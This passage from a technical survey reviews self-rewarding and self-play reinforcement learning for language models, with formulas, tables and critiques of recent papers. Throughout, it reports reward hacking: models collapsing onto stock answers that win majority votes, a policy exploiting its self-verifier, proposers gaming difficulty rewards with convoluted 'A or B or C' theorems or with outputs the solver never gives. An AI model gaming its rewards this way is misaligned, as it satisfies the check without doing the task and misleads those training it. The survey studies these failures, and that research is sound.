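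Hwang and colleagues got a much better result from a kernel than Ding did, probably because the networks changed in different ways. Hwang and colleagues trained only small added matrices, known as LoRA adapters, and the kernel stayed nearly constant until the race was over. They tested only single-letter answers, so it isn't clear whether the forecasts would work for long mathematical solutions.

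The early stage of training, when several answers are still common, matters because the correct answer is often among them. For the smaller Qwen model, the most common answer was wrong and the second most common was right on 113 of the 500 questions. Someone with a few labels could use a forecast of which answer the model will settle on to find the questions where the outcome is still open. Once the model has settled on a wrong answer, it is too late for a remedy that relies on the model sampling the right one.

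### How much exploration is enough

Exploration here means anything in the reward or the loss that keeps probability spread over several answers. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) calculated how strong exploration has to be to prevent collapse. Their theory covers one problem at a time, so by "collapse" they mean lock-in.

In their simplest case, an answer's reward is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and a second term of strength $c$ pulls the policy toward a uniform distribution over $n$ possible answers. Suppose one answer has probability $M$ and the rest share the remainder equally. The reward and the pull balance when

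$$c = \frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M)$$

With ten answers, one answer always comes to dominate if $c$ is below 0.10, and the probabilities always even out if $c$ is above 0.278. Between these values, the outcome depends on where the policy starts. At $c = 0.2$, for example, the equation has two solutions, 23.5% and 76.5%. A leading answer that starts below 23.5% loses its lead, while one that starts above 23.5% moves toward 76.5% and stays there.

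Undoing lock-in therefore takes more exploration than preventing it. A leading answer with a probability of 20% falls back if $c$ is above 0.18, but one that has reached 50% falls back only if $c$ is above 0.278. According to the theory, temperature changes the speed of training but not where it ends, which explains why tuning it only delayed the decline in He and colleagues' runs.

#### Where to add a bonus

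Pulling the policy toward a uniform distribution prevents lock-in, but it also removes any preference between answers, so the policy isn't much use for solving problems. A bonus for rare answers is more practical. Hwang and Hwang give each rollout a bonus of $-c\ln(\text{share})$, where the share is the fraction of rollouts in the group that gave the same answer.

Near lock-in, a typical informative group of $G$ rollouts has $G-1$ copies of the leading answer and one other answer. The leading answer earns 1 for winning the vote plus a bonus of $c\ln\frac{G}{G-1}$. The other answer earns only its bonus of $c\ln G$. The rare answer earns more if

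$$c\ln G > 1 + c\ln\frac{G}{G-1}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad c > \frac{1}{\ln(G-1)}$$

For groups of eight, the threshold is 0.514. Adding the bonus before GRPO divides by the standard deviation doesn't change the threshold, because the division rescales the reward and the bonus equally. The threshold is also the same whether or not the policy has already collapsed.

If training adds the bonus after the division, the division rescales only the vote reward. In the group above, the standard deviation of the vote rewards is $\sqrt7/8$, or about 0.33, so the division makes the vote about three times as strong. The bonus then has to reach 1.554 to rescue a collapsed policy and 1.375 to keep a healthy one from collapsing. A coefficient that would work if training added the bonus before the division can therefore be too small.

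Hwang and Hwang tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that the initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. After 200 steps without a bonus, at least 95% of the samples gave the same answer on 66% to 79% of the problems they counted. Adding a bonus with a coefficient of 0.6 before the division reduced this share to at most 1.9%, while adding it after the division left the share nearly unchanged, at 62% to 77%. These ranges cover five or six random seeds, so the effect of placement is convincing.

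Single-attempt accuracy improved much less with the bonus. It rose from 35.4% to 48.1% during training without the bonus, but only to 36.5% with it. The bonus did preserve more correct answers, with a pass@32 of 71.0% against 56.1%. To test whether these answers were usable, Hwang and Hwang had a separate scoring model pick the best of 32 solutions. This gave 56.9% with the bonus and 52.6% without it. The model before any training reached 60.3%, so someone with a good way to choose among samples would have done better not to train it at all.

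One of Hwang and Hwang's proofs helps explain this. An exploration term that treats all answers alike never changes their order on a problem considered in isolation, so it can keep a correct minority answer available but can't make it the most likely one. The bonus stopped the reward from driving the samples toward a single answer over these 200 steps, but it did not make the vote more accurate.

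#### Balancing answers across problems

Ding's remedy encourages variety across problems instead of within each one. It adds a bonus of $\beta$ times the entropy of the answers pooled over a batch. If half the problems favour + and half favour −, this entropy is at its maximum and the bonus has no effect, so the answer distribution for each problem can sharpen as usual. If the whole batch shifts toward one answer, the bonus counteracts the shift. In the toy model, any $\beta$ above 0.5 stops the shared push from growing.

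With the bonus at $\beta = 0.5$ or above, no run collapsed in the simulations, and accuracy stayed close to its starting level. In the small Transformer, seven of eight runs collapsed to one answer without the bonus, but none of 24 did with a $\beta$ of at least 0.5.

But the Transformer's accuracy still fell to the level of guessing. It gave balanced, confident answers by an arbitrary rule unrelated to the sums. The usual measure of answer diversity no longer showed a collapse, even though reward was still decoupled from accuracy. Ding explains that a network has many shared directions, and that when the bonus blocks the strongest one, another takes over.

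### Combining and correcting the signals

Other remedies change how the model scores itself, in the hope that two signals will be harder to satisfy than one. *Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) combines agreement with confidence. Each rollout's agreement reward is the fraction of the group that gave the same answer, and its confidence reward is self-certainty. The method normalises the two rewards separately within each group before averaging them. Otherwise, self-certainty dominates the updates by roughly a factor of ten because its values vary on a larger scale.

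In Joarder and colleagues' experiments, training on agreement alone led to longer answers and rising entropy, while training on self-certainty alone led to templates of about 100 tokens. Combining the two signals helped, but the model still deteriorated at around step 240.

They therefore added a penalty on the tokens that contribute most to the loss of entropy. To find these tokens, they multiply the difference between each token's log-probability and the batch average by the same difference for its advantage. The product is large when a token is already likely and belongs to a well-rewarded rollout, so reinforcing it concentrates the distribution further. The penalty applies to the 2% of tokens with the largest products and discourages their probabilities from changing much in one update.

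With this penalty, Qwen2.5-1.5B retained about 89% of its best GSM8K score after 340 steps, close to the result for training on true answers. The models trained on a single reward had fallen to 0% by then. The run was fairly long, covering the MATH training problems between five and six times.

Still, this method seems to delay collapse rather than prevent it. The penalty compares each token's probability with its value at the start of the current update, so it slows the model's changes but doesn't keep the model near any fixed point. A model can also score highly on both parts of the combined reward by confidently giving one stock answer to every problem. Only a longer run could show whether the model eventually learns to do this, which took about 1,000 steps in He and colleagues' most stable single-reward run.

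Several other methods try to make the vote itself harder to win. He et al. describe some of them but don't include them in their training comparison. Co-Reward also rewards an answer for matching the majority on a reworded version of the question, which should catch answers that depend on the wording. It wouldn't catch a misconception that survives rewording, and a stock answer would win both votes. RLCCF pools votes from several models and gives more weight to those that answer consistently. This can correct an error that only one model makes, but not one they share, and consistency is a poor guide to which model is right if some of them have already settled on fixed answers.

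CoVo, another 2025 method, bases its reward on how consistently the intermediate steps of a solution support its final answer and how much they waver, with an added term for curiosity. A policy that wrote random text before a stock answer, as Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model did, might well lose reward under CoVo. The method may therefore prevent that crude form of collapse, but it would not penalize a fluent, steady argument for a wrong answer, so the model could still become more consistent in its mistakes.

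## Whether the fault lies in the reward or in the training data

The remedies for collapse described so far change how a model scores its answers or how fast it learns from the scores. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue that when a model also writes its own tasks, stability depends mainly on a *data gate* rather than on these factors. The gate is a filter that controls which of those tasks enter the training pool. In their experiments, a strict gate kept training stable even when the solver's only reward was agreement with itself. Without the gate, training failed on Python programs even when the reward came from the programs' true outputs.

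### Seven versions of one loop

The loop follows Absolute Zero, with Qwen3-4B-Base as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a short Python program with an input and states the output it expects. As in Absolute Zero, the gate admits a program only if it runs successfully twice with the same output. The solver must then predict what the program prints. Each step draws eight solver prompts from a mixture of new and older tasks and samples 16 rollouts for each.

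A solver with a grounded reward earns 1 for matching the program's real output. A solver with an intrinsic reward earns the fraction of answers in its group that match its own. If 16 answers consist of nine copies of one answer, four of another and three of a third, each copy earns 0.56, 0.25 or 0.19 respectively. The mean reward is 0.41, so only the nine copies of the most common answer have a positive advantage, as they would under a majority vote.

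The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate over eight fresh attempts. In the grounded version, an attempt succeeds if it matches the program's real output. In the intrinsic version, it succeeds if it matches the output the proposer supplied. An intrinsic proposer can therefore get the full reward by supplying an output that the solver never gives, whether or not that output is correct.

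Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small language built for the purpose, with 15 operators and two integer variables. In this language, `MAX(x, NEG(y))` gives 5 when $x = 2$ and $y = -5$. An expression either has exactly one integer value or fails, for instance by dividing by zero. The gate admits an expression only if it has a value at every point of a 25-point grid of inputs.

The table gives final accuracy on held-out tasks.

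| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Intrinsic | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Intrinsic | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
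| Intrinsic | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Replacing the true outputs with agreement lowered the Python score by only four points when the gate was on. All four Python runs with the gate off ended below 1%, far worse than the untrained model. The results followed the same pattern on two tests that the solver hadn't trained for, predicting a program's input and writing code.

### Two routes to collapse

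As with majority voting, the easiest way for a solver to raise an agreement reward is to settle on one answer, right or wrong. Pu and colleagues track this with the *intrinsic-grounded gap*, the average agreement reward minus accuracy on the true outputs. In the two ungated Python runs with this reward, the gap reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, meaning that the solver almost always agreed with itself but was almost never right.

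Under self-agreement, the solver can earn more reward on bad tasks than on good ones, so low reward can't be relied on to limit the influence of bad tasks. Suppose the solver predicts a valid program's output correctly in 60% of attempts and its errors are all different. In groups of 16, its average reward is 0.40. If it gives the same reply to a broken program in 95% of attempts, its average reward on that program is 0.91.

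The higher average reward doesn't by itself make the solver favor bad tasks, because GRPO compares rollouts only within a task. The harm more likely comes through shared parameters, as in Ding's model. Training on broken programs strengthens the stock reply, which then starts winning votes on valid programs too.

Solvers with a grounded reward failed on Python for a different reason. Without the gate, the pool filled with programs whose output isn't fixed. For example, a program that prints a set of words can list them in a different order on each run. Other programs depended on how Python displays decimals or on side effects. Pu and colleagues conclude that the reward became uninformative.

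This explains why accuracy didn't rise, but it's less clear why it fell from 14% to under 1%. If every rollout scores 0, the model isn't updated. Random scores can damage a model, as they did in a control run by Zhao and colleagues, but Pu and colleagues don't show that this happened here. Programs that crash have no true output, so on those tasks even the "grounded" reward had nothing to compare an answer with.

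#### What the small language isolates

In the small language, only the ungated solvers rewarded for agreement fell clearly below the starting accuracy of 0.53. The ungated solvers with a grounded reward scored 0.50 and 0.58. Each score comes from 150 test items, so its standard error is about 0.04. Rewarding agreement can therefore cause collapse without Python's unstable outputs or what the model learned about Python in pretraining. The collapse with true outputs does seem to need an environment like Python.

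The result also limits the paper's main claim. In the small language, training collapsed only when both the gate and a grounded solver reward were missing. The gated runs scored higher, at 0.60 to 0.63, but the best ungated run with a grounded reward was within sampling error of them.

The agreement collapse here probably comes from expressions with no value. These should have no effect under a grounded reward, but self-agreement still reinforces the most common answer to them. Ambiguous outputs can't explain the collapse, since no expression has more than one value.

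#### A proposer with access to the truth

Pu and colleagues also report what they call the *Grounded Proposer Paradox*. Without the gate, a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed faster on Python when its proposer had access to the true outputs. They suggest that such a proposer writes cleaner, better-structured programs, so the solver's answers agree more easily.

The reward formula suggests a simpler explanation. A grounded proposer earns most when the solver is wrong, so it learns to propose programs that the solver gets wrong. If the solver's wrong answers to those programs mostly agree, the agreement reward reinforces them. An intrinsic proposer has a weaker incentive to find such programs, because it can also earn reward by giving a wrong output for a program the solver gets right.

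Either way, the evidence is thin, mainly one pair of training curves on Python, where both runs ended near zero. In the small language, the solver ended at 0.38 with the grounded proposer and 0.18 with the intrinsic one. The paradox is therefore about the speed of collapse on Python and doesn't show that access to the truth makes the final result worse.

### Letting some bad programs through

Pu and colleagues tested how strict the gate has to be by letting a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the failed programs into the pool. Both roles had intrinsic rewards, and each run used one of seven values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 100%.

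With no leak, the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training tasks averaged 0.16 late in training, although the paper elsewhere describes the gap under a strict gate as near zero. With a 5% leak, the gap rose to 0.44, but accuracy on held-out programs barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Held-out accuracy was 0.651 with a 20% leak and fell to 0.004 with a 40% leak.

A 5% leak doesn't mean that 5% of the pool is bad. If a share $f$ of the proposed programs fail, the bad share of the admitted programs is

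$$\frac{\varepsilon f}{\varepsilon f + 1 - f}$$

With a leak rate of $\varepsilon = 0.05$, about 5% of the pool is contaminated if half the proposals fail, and about 31% if nine tenths do. A proposer that gets worse during training can therefore increasingly contaminate the pool even though the leak rate stays the same.

Counting the bad programs may explain part of the jump in the gap. If the solver always agrees on an answer to them and that answer always counts as wrong, each has a gap of 1. If they made up a third of the training tasks, the average would rise from 0.16 to 0.44 with no change on the valid ones. At a 5% leak, they would reach a third only if about nine in ten proposals failed, so this effect may explain only some of the increase. But it would help explain why held-out accuracy hardly moved.

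#### What to monitor

The gap is a useful warning sign, and for programs it requires no human labels, because running the code gives the true output. It's better to measure it only on valid tasks, so that a rise reflects a change in the solver and not just in the mixture of tasks. The average gap can also hide tasks on which the solver's answers agree but are wrong, because tasks with a negative gap can offset them. In the earlier example, where the solver is right 60% of the time and its errors are scattered, agreement is 0.40 and the gap is −0.20.

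The gap rises early as the leak rate increases, but the leak experiment compares separate runs, so it doesn't show how many steps of warning the gap would give within one run. A high gap also didn't mean that failure was close, since the run with a 5% leak had a gap of 0.44 and kept nearly all its accuracy.

The choice of test also affects whether the failure is visible. At a 40% leak, accuracy on the training task had already fallen to 0.4%, but an average over several kinds of test was still 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. The run with no leak reached 0.619 on the same measure. Someone who looked only at that average might have concluded that training had achieved little, and missed the collapse on the training task.

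Damage can also take hundreds of steps to appear. In another run, Pu and colleagues trained with a strict gate for 150 steps and then allowed a 5% leak. Accuracy stayed close to that of the strict run through step 400, but by step 450 it was 0.420 against 0.674, and at step 500 it was 0.481 against 0.686. This is hard to reconcile with the run that had a 5% leak from the start and lost almost no accuracy. Without repeated runs, it's impossible to tell whether the timing of the leak matters or whether such drops sometimes happen by chance.

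### The gate is an outside check

The self-agreement reward has no access to ground truth, as Pu and colleagues say, but the loop as a whole does, because the gate runs every program. The gate doesn't give the solver a program's output, but it does ensure that each question has one definite answer. The experiment therefore shows that grounding can enter through the data as well as through the reward, but it doesn't show that a model can do without grounding.

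Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, give a more direct demonstration with the same base model. Python rounds halves to the nearest even number, so it rounds 54.5 to 54, but the untrained model usually predicts 55. The model made this kind of mistake in about 61% of samples on test items designed to expose it. The researchers then had the model write programs and state their outputs, and fine-tuned it on its own solutions that matched the stated outputs. After three rounds, the error rate was 67% in one run and 42% in another.

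When the model trained only on tasks where its stated output matched the real one, the error rate fell to 16% and 19% in the two runs. The labels still came from the model, but the filter had removed the false ones. Training on the real outputs reduced the rate to 4% in both runs. Some of the improvement may have had other causes, since the rate also fell to 37% and 56% in control runs that never trained on such cases. Still, filtering the model's own labels produced most of the improvement that training on the real outputs did.

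This filter is stricter than the one in *Survive or Collapse*, because it checks the answer, not just whether the program produces one. Neither filter can check whether a program does what a question asks. Chauhan and colleagues taught the model to misread "at most 7" as "below 7", so it counted one such number in the list 4, 7, 7, 9 instead of three. The model then wrote questions in words and programs that supplied the answers. In the first round of one run, the programs ran successfully but followed the misreading on all 431 tasks that the researchers could check.

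After training on the answers from these programs, the model was correct in at most 3% of samples on the relevant test items. Training instead on answers from programs written by a copy of the model without the misreading raised this to between 23% and 58% after three rounds. Pu and colleagues' solver is given the program itself, so this kind of error can't arise there. Their task is unusually favourable to a gate that runs code.

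#### Is valid data enough?

Earlier experiments suggest that the training data isn't at fault. The problems in MATH and DAPO come from people, and nearly all have one definite answer, so they would pass almost any test of validity. Shafayat et al. and He et al. nevertheless saw models collapse when trained on these problems with majority voting as the reward.

The gated runs in *Survive or Collapse* may have been too short for this to happen. They lasted up to 700 steps with eight solver prompts each, or 5,600 prompts in total, whereas He and colleagues' most stable run went through about 64,000 before it collapsed. The small task pool may also have helped prevent collapse. Late in the strictly gated run, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool, so the solver mostly practised old tasks. He and colleagues had found small training sets much safer than large ones. But the lack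 of new tasks also limited learning, which slowed after about 160 steps and stopped after about 440, even with true outputs as the reward.

All the runs used one 4-billion-parameter model. Pu and colleagues don't report repeated runs with different seeds, and their paper has no limitations section. These limits matter less for the gate's effect on Python, because three gated runs ended near 0.7 and four ungated runs ended near zero. The evidence is much weaker for the finer claims, about the paradox and the exact leak rates at which things go wrong.

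### A gate without a program to run

A Python interpreter can't check mathematics questions written in words, so R-Zero filters them by how much the solver's answers agree. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Questioning the Questions* that this filter makes the data worse. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol judge samples of 200 questions from each round of R-Zero. Before filtering, the share of valid questions, meaning those without contradictions, ambiguities or missing conditions, fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Filtering lowered the fifth round's share further, to 27.6%.

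This is probably because the solver tends to answer badly posed questions inconsistently, so they pass the filter, while many clear questions fail it because the solver answers them consistently. Based on these percentages, the odds that a question was valid were about 40% lower after the filter than before it. A filter that relies on agreement among the solver's answers therefore has the same fault as a reward based on that agreement.

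Li and colleagues also tested directly whether invalid questions hurt training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 1,273 generated questions, 507 of them invalid, and again on the same set after GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired those 507. The average score over seven mathematics benchmarks was 46.5% with the original questions and 49.9% with the repaired ones. This is good evidence that the training data are partly at fault, though the stronger model may also have improved the questions in other ways.

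The proposed remedy, R-Quest, first trains the solver to recognise invalid questions, using labels from GPT-5.6-Sol. The solver then rejects a question if more than half of its attempts judge it invalid. A frozen copy of the base model also compares each question with eight others from the batch, and the proposer receives no reward for a question of the same type as any of them. By contrast, R-Zero's word-based penalty had split the most common type of question in one sample into 22 separate groups.

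Over ten rounds, R-Quest raised the model's mathematics average from 46.2% to 51.9%. R-Zero peaked at 49.1% in the third round and fell to 34.6% by the tenth, a much worse decline than in the four cycles of its original paper. Removing the validity check from R-Quest led to a late collapse, while removing the check for repetition caused only a mild decline. However, R-Quest still uses outside information after the start. Each round mixes in original labelled questions, equal to 10% of the training data, to keep the solver able to spot invalid questions.

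Invalid questions don't explain all of R-Zero's decline. By the tenth round, its majority answer was correct on only 2% of the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol judged valid, compared with 55% for R-Quest. Invalid questions may have damaged the solver in earlier rounds, but by the tenth, majority voting was producing false labels even for valid questions.

### Valid tasks that teach nothing

A task can pass a strict validity check and still be useless. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) distinguishes validity, which can be determined by a check that takes little compute, from usefulness, which requires the solver's attempts. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play for much longer than earlier work had and found, in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, that even those attempts measure only difficulty.

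The solver, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, was trained to prove theorems in Lean, a language where a program checks every step of a proof. Incorrect proofs therefore earn no reward, and a theorem with an accepted proof is certainly true. The solver had 3,323 target theorems. For each one it hadn't yet proved, a proposer wrote a related but simpler theorem for practice. The proposer earned more reward for practice theorems that the solver proved only occasionally, and none for those it never proved or proved most easily.

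After about 4 million attempted proofs, the proposer started to write long theorems of the form "A or B or C", whose parts often had little to do with one another. Eventually more than 80% of its theorems had this form, compared with under 10% of the targets, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Such a theorem is true if any one of its parts is, but the solver has to find a part it can prove, so this was probably an easy way for the proposer to reach the rewarded level of difficulty. The solver had more provable practice theorems than before, but they didn't help it prove more targets.

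Bailey and colleagues dealt with this by adding a *Guide*, a frozen copy of the same model that scores each practice theorem. It rates relevance to the target from 0 to 5, complexity from 0 to 4, and whether there are redundant assumptions (1 if so, 0 if not). If the complexity is 3 or more, the score is 0. Otherwise it is

$$\max\big(0,\; \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy})\big)$$

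The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by the difficulty reward. A fairly relevant theorem (rated 4) with low complexity (1) and no redundant assumptions scores 6. A theorem made of unrelated alternatives scores 0, so it earns no reward however well it matches the solver's ability. With the Guide, the proposer's theorems stayed about the same length and form as the targets throughout training.

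The Guide improved the theorems much more than it improved the solver. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to estimate the share of targets each method would eventually prove, which came to 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. They advise caution about differences below 1.1 points, so a 1.6-point difference is only modest evidence that the Guide helps the solver. Both versions did clearly better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets. A version that didn't use the Guide or show the proposer the targets did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning, although the solver found its theorems difficult. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from basing the practice theorems on particular unsolved problems.

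The Guide also contains much human judgment. Bailey and colleagues wrote its instructions after a long trial run, in which they read the proposer's theorems, identified flaws and revised the prompt to penalise them. Because the Guide is frozen, it may miss new kinds of useless theorem, and Bailey and colleagues expect harder problems to require a Guide that learns. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) starts from the same problem of needlessly complex theorems but proposes a measure of diversity instead of a judge.

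These results suggest that reward design still matters after a gate has removed invalid tasks. Useless but valid theorems wasted computation without making the solver collapse, which fits Pu and colleagues' view that valid data protects against the worst failures. To get more from valid tasks, researchers have to change the proposer's reward, as Bailey and colleagues did and as *CompassPlay* does in loops where Python or Lean checks the answers.

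How the solver learns from its rewards matters too. When Bailey and colleagues trained it with CISPO, a relative of GRPO, its entropy fell quickly and it proved most practice theorems either every time or never. The proposer then received almost no reward, and self-play did no better than training on the targets alone, even though Lean had checked every proof.

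## Whether external rewards escape the problem

In Bailey and colleagues' self-play, Lean could check whether every proof was correct, but not whether a theorem was worth proving. Every external reward leaves something unchecked in this way, and its resistance to reward hacking depends on what it leaves unchecked.

He and colleagues divide external rewards into two groups. The first group comes from unlabelled text. RPT, for instance, rewards a model for correctly predicting the next token of an existing document. The second relies on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. LADDER, for instance, trains models on integrals, which can be hard to solve, but it can check a proposed answer just by evaluating it numerically at sampled points.

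The table lists the main kinds of check, along with the use of a few human examples.

| Source of the check | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Running a program | The output for the inputs tried | Other inputs, and whether the program does what the question asked |
| Proof checker | Whether the proof establishes the formal statement | Whether the statement is the intended one, or worth proving |
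| Numerical test | Agreement at the sampled points | Agreement everywhere else |
| Text corpus | Whether an answer matches one taken from a document | Whether the document is right and the question is fair |
| A few human examples | The answers to those examples | The answers to problems the model writes itself |

The gaps can be small. The derivative of $x^2/2$ is $x$, which equals $|x|$ at every positive point, so a test that samples only positive points would accept $x^2/2$ as the integral of $|x|$. Adding a few negative points closes that gap, but others are harder to close. AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, trained on millions of problems that software had translated into formal language. A proof checker can't detect whether the translation changed the problem.

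He and colleagues argue that external rewards scale better because a checker doesn't get weaker as the model improves. A compiler is as reliable on a sophisticated program as on a simple one, whereas a majority vote changes with the model that produces it. This is right about what the checker tests, but the reward as a whole can still become less reliable, because a stronger model is also better at finding answers that pass the test without serving its purpose. The checker also needs a task with a definite answer. Pu and colleagues' solvers collapsed on Python without a gate, even when their reward came from true outputs.

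### A model that checks its own arithmetic

He and colleagues used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, as a case study of external rewards. For example, 3, 7 and 25 can make 46, as $25 + 3 \times 7$. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on another 1,000. The model wrote a solution, then judged in response to a second prompt whether the solution used each number once and reached the target. Its true-or-false verdict was the reward.

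Both models reached higher accuracy this way than with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. Around step 200, the share of rewards that matched the truth fell, which He and colleagues attribute to the policy trying to exploit the verifier. That share then recovered and settled above 50%, while the true solve rate kept rising. Qwen3-1.7B, the instruction-tuned version of the smaller model, rose from above 60% accuracy to above 80%.

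He et al. present this as support for external rewards, but the reward came from the model's own judgement rather than a program's check, so it is intrinsic under the definition used here. The experiment shows that asking a model to check an answer can work better than rewarding its confidence, but it can't show that an independent checker resists hacking.

Even a poor verifier can help. Suppose it accepts a share $a$ of correct answers and a share $b$ of wrong ones, and the model solves a share $p$ of its attempts. The average advantages are then

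$$\bar A_{\text{correct}} = (1-p)(a-b), \qquad \bar A_{\text{wrong}} = -p\,(a-b)$$

Suppose a verifier accepts correct answers with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$, and a fraction $p$ of answers are correct. If the mean reward is subtracted from each reward, training favors correct answers on average whenever $a$ exceeds $b$. With $a = 0.9$, $b = 0.6$ and $p = 0.4$, correct answers average $+0.18$ and wrong ones $-0.12$, although only 60% of the rewards are accurate. But if the verifier always accepts one kind of wrong answer, each such answer gets $+0.28$, more than the average for correct answers, and training pushes the policy to produce more of them.

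The recovery in reward accuracy is also weaker evidence of learning than the rising solve rate. Reward accuracy can rise without any improvement in the verifier, because there are more correct answers to accept. With the same verifier, reward accuracy is 50% when the model solves 20% of its attempts and 70% when it solves 60%.

The paper's text mentions a dip near step 200 but not the total number of training steps, so it's unclear whether self-verification lasted longer than the most stable majority-voting run.

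The quality of this check also depended on the model. He and colleagues tried two verification prompts. The instruction-tuned model learned with both, but the smaller base model learned only with the one that told it not to look for its own solution and to reject anything that wasn't a valid expression. A program that adds up the numbers would work equally well for either model.

### Answers taken from documents

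Most subjects have no compiler or proof checker. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a collection of 20,000 documents instead. One model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer reads a passage, writes a question and takes the answer from the passage, so the training label doesn't depend on a vote. The solver has to answer without seeing the passage.

The proposer still earns a difficulty reward. If $v$ is the variance of the marks on eight attempts, each marked 1 or 0, it earns

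$$r = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(v - 0.25)^2}{0.02}\right)$$

The proposer gets a reward of 1 for a question that the solver answers correctly in four of eight attempts, 0.37 if one attempt is correct, and 0.04 if none is. It gets a penalty of 0.1 for a badly formatted question.

After 640 training steps with SPICE, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks rose from 35.8% to 44.9%. The score of OctoThinker-8B, a Llama model with extra mathematical training, rose from 20.5% to 32.4%. SPICE beat R-Zero and Absolute Zero on all four models tested. The gains on the Llama models are reassuring because many self-grading results depend on Qwen.

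Liu, Jin and colleagues also tested later versions of the proposer and solver against the other role's version from step 200. Solvers' success rate on the old proposer's questions rose from 55% to 85% with training, which is clear evidence that the solver improved. The old solver's success rate fell from 55% to 35% as the proposer trained, which could mean that the questions became harder or that more of them became unanswerable without the passage.

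The validity check wouldn't tell these apart, because it only requires that a question have the right format and that a program can parse it. The prompt asks for questions that someone could answer without the document, but the reward doesn't test for this. If a multiple-choice question asks how many people attended an unnamed meeting, a solver that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and over eight attempts the proposer earns about 0.68 on average. A solver would almost never guess the number in a free-form version, so the proposer would earn almost nothing for it. The weakness is therefore mostly in the multiple-choice format, though in either format the check would miss a wrong answer taken from a passage.

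### A small share of human examples

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang et al., 2025) keeps R-Zero's difficulty reward and repetition penalty but adds human data. Its method, R-Few, uses 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a set of 232,000 questions and answers collected from the web. The proposer's prompt contains up to five of these examples, chosen at random. The solver trains on both the human examples and the proposer's questions, keeping only those of medium difficulty.

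The table gives average scores over nine benchmarks. General-Reasoner is a model trained on the whole of WebInstruct.

| Training | Human examples | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | about 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | about 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | 0, but 20,000 documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

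The SPICE scores come from that paper's own runs, so a difference of about one point from R-Few means little. More than half of R-Few's lead over R-Zero on the 8B model comes from two small tests, AMC and GPQA-Diamond. On the other seven benchmarks, the lead is between 1.0 and 3.0 points.

R-Few uses human examples to guide the proposer's questions, but it still grades the solver's answers to the new questions by majority vote. If the solver is consistently wrong about a kind of question, R-Few will reinforce the mistake unless the human examples happen to correct it. Yu, Liang and colleagues report that the method delays the plateau seen in R-Zero, makes training more stable, and reduces drift, in which a model reinforces its own biases from round to round.

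### Rewarding tasks that point the right way

*CompassPlay* estimates the solver's progress from gradients, which avoids SOAR's nested training runs. Take a proposed task with a verified solution, and let $g$ be the gradient of the solver's loss on that solution. Let $L_{\text{ref}}$ be its loss on a set of reference solutions, with gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the task would reduce the reference loss by

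$$L_{\text{ref}}(\theta) - L_{\text{ref}}(\theta - \eta g) \approx \eta\, g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}$$

This product also grows with the length of $g$, so a task can score well just by having a large gradient. If the reference gradient is $(3, 4)$, a task with gradient $(6, 8)$ points in the same direction and scores 50, while a task with gradient $(20, 0)$ points in a different direction but scores 60. *CompassPlay* therefore rewards the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 for the first task and 0.6 for the second. A task is eligible only if the solver gets it right in some but not all attempts.

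The first experiment used Absolute Zero's coding loop with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The proposer never saw the reference set, which contained 32 mathematics problems with solutions. Training with the cosine reward gave an average accuracy of 58.4% on three coding benchmarks and 50.4% on five mathematics benchmarks. Training with Absolute Zero's difficulty reward gave 56.9% and 47.7%.

Each average covers three random seeds. Judging by the spread between seeds, the lead is about 3.5 standard errors on code but only 1.5 on mathematics. Computing the gradients also takes time, so 200 steps take 95 GPU-hours, compared with 71 for the difficulty reward. With 69 GPU-hours of compute, the leads shrink to 1.0 and 0.7 points. As with SOAR, the new reward uses information that the difficulty reward lacks, in this case 32 worked solutions.

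#### Copying the reference

The second experiment, in Lean, used Bailey and colleagues' 3,323 target theorems. The proposer received a theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a new one based on it, with the solver's proof of the original as the reference. The proposer could therefore see the theorem its reward was based on, and the easiest way to match that theorem's gradient was to repeat it.

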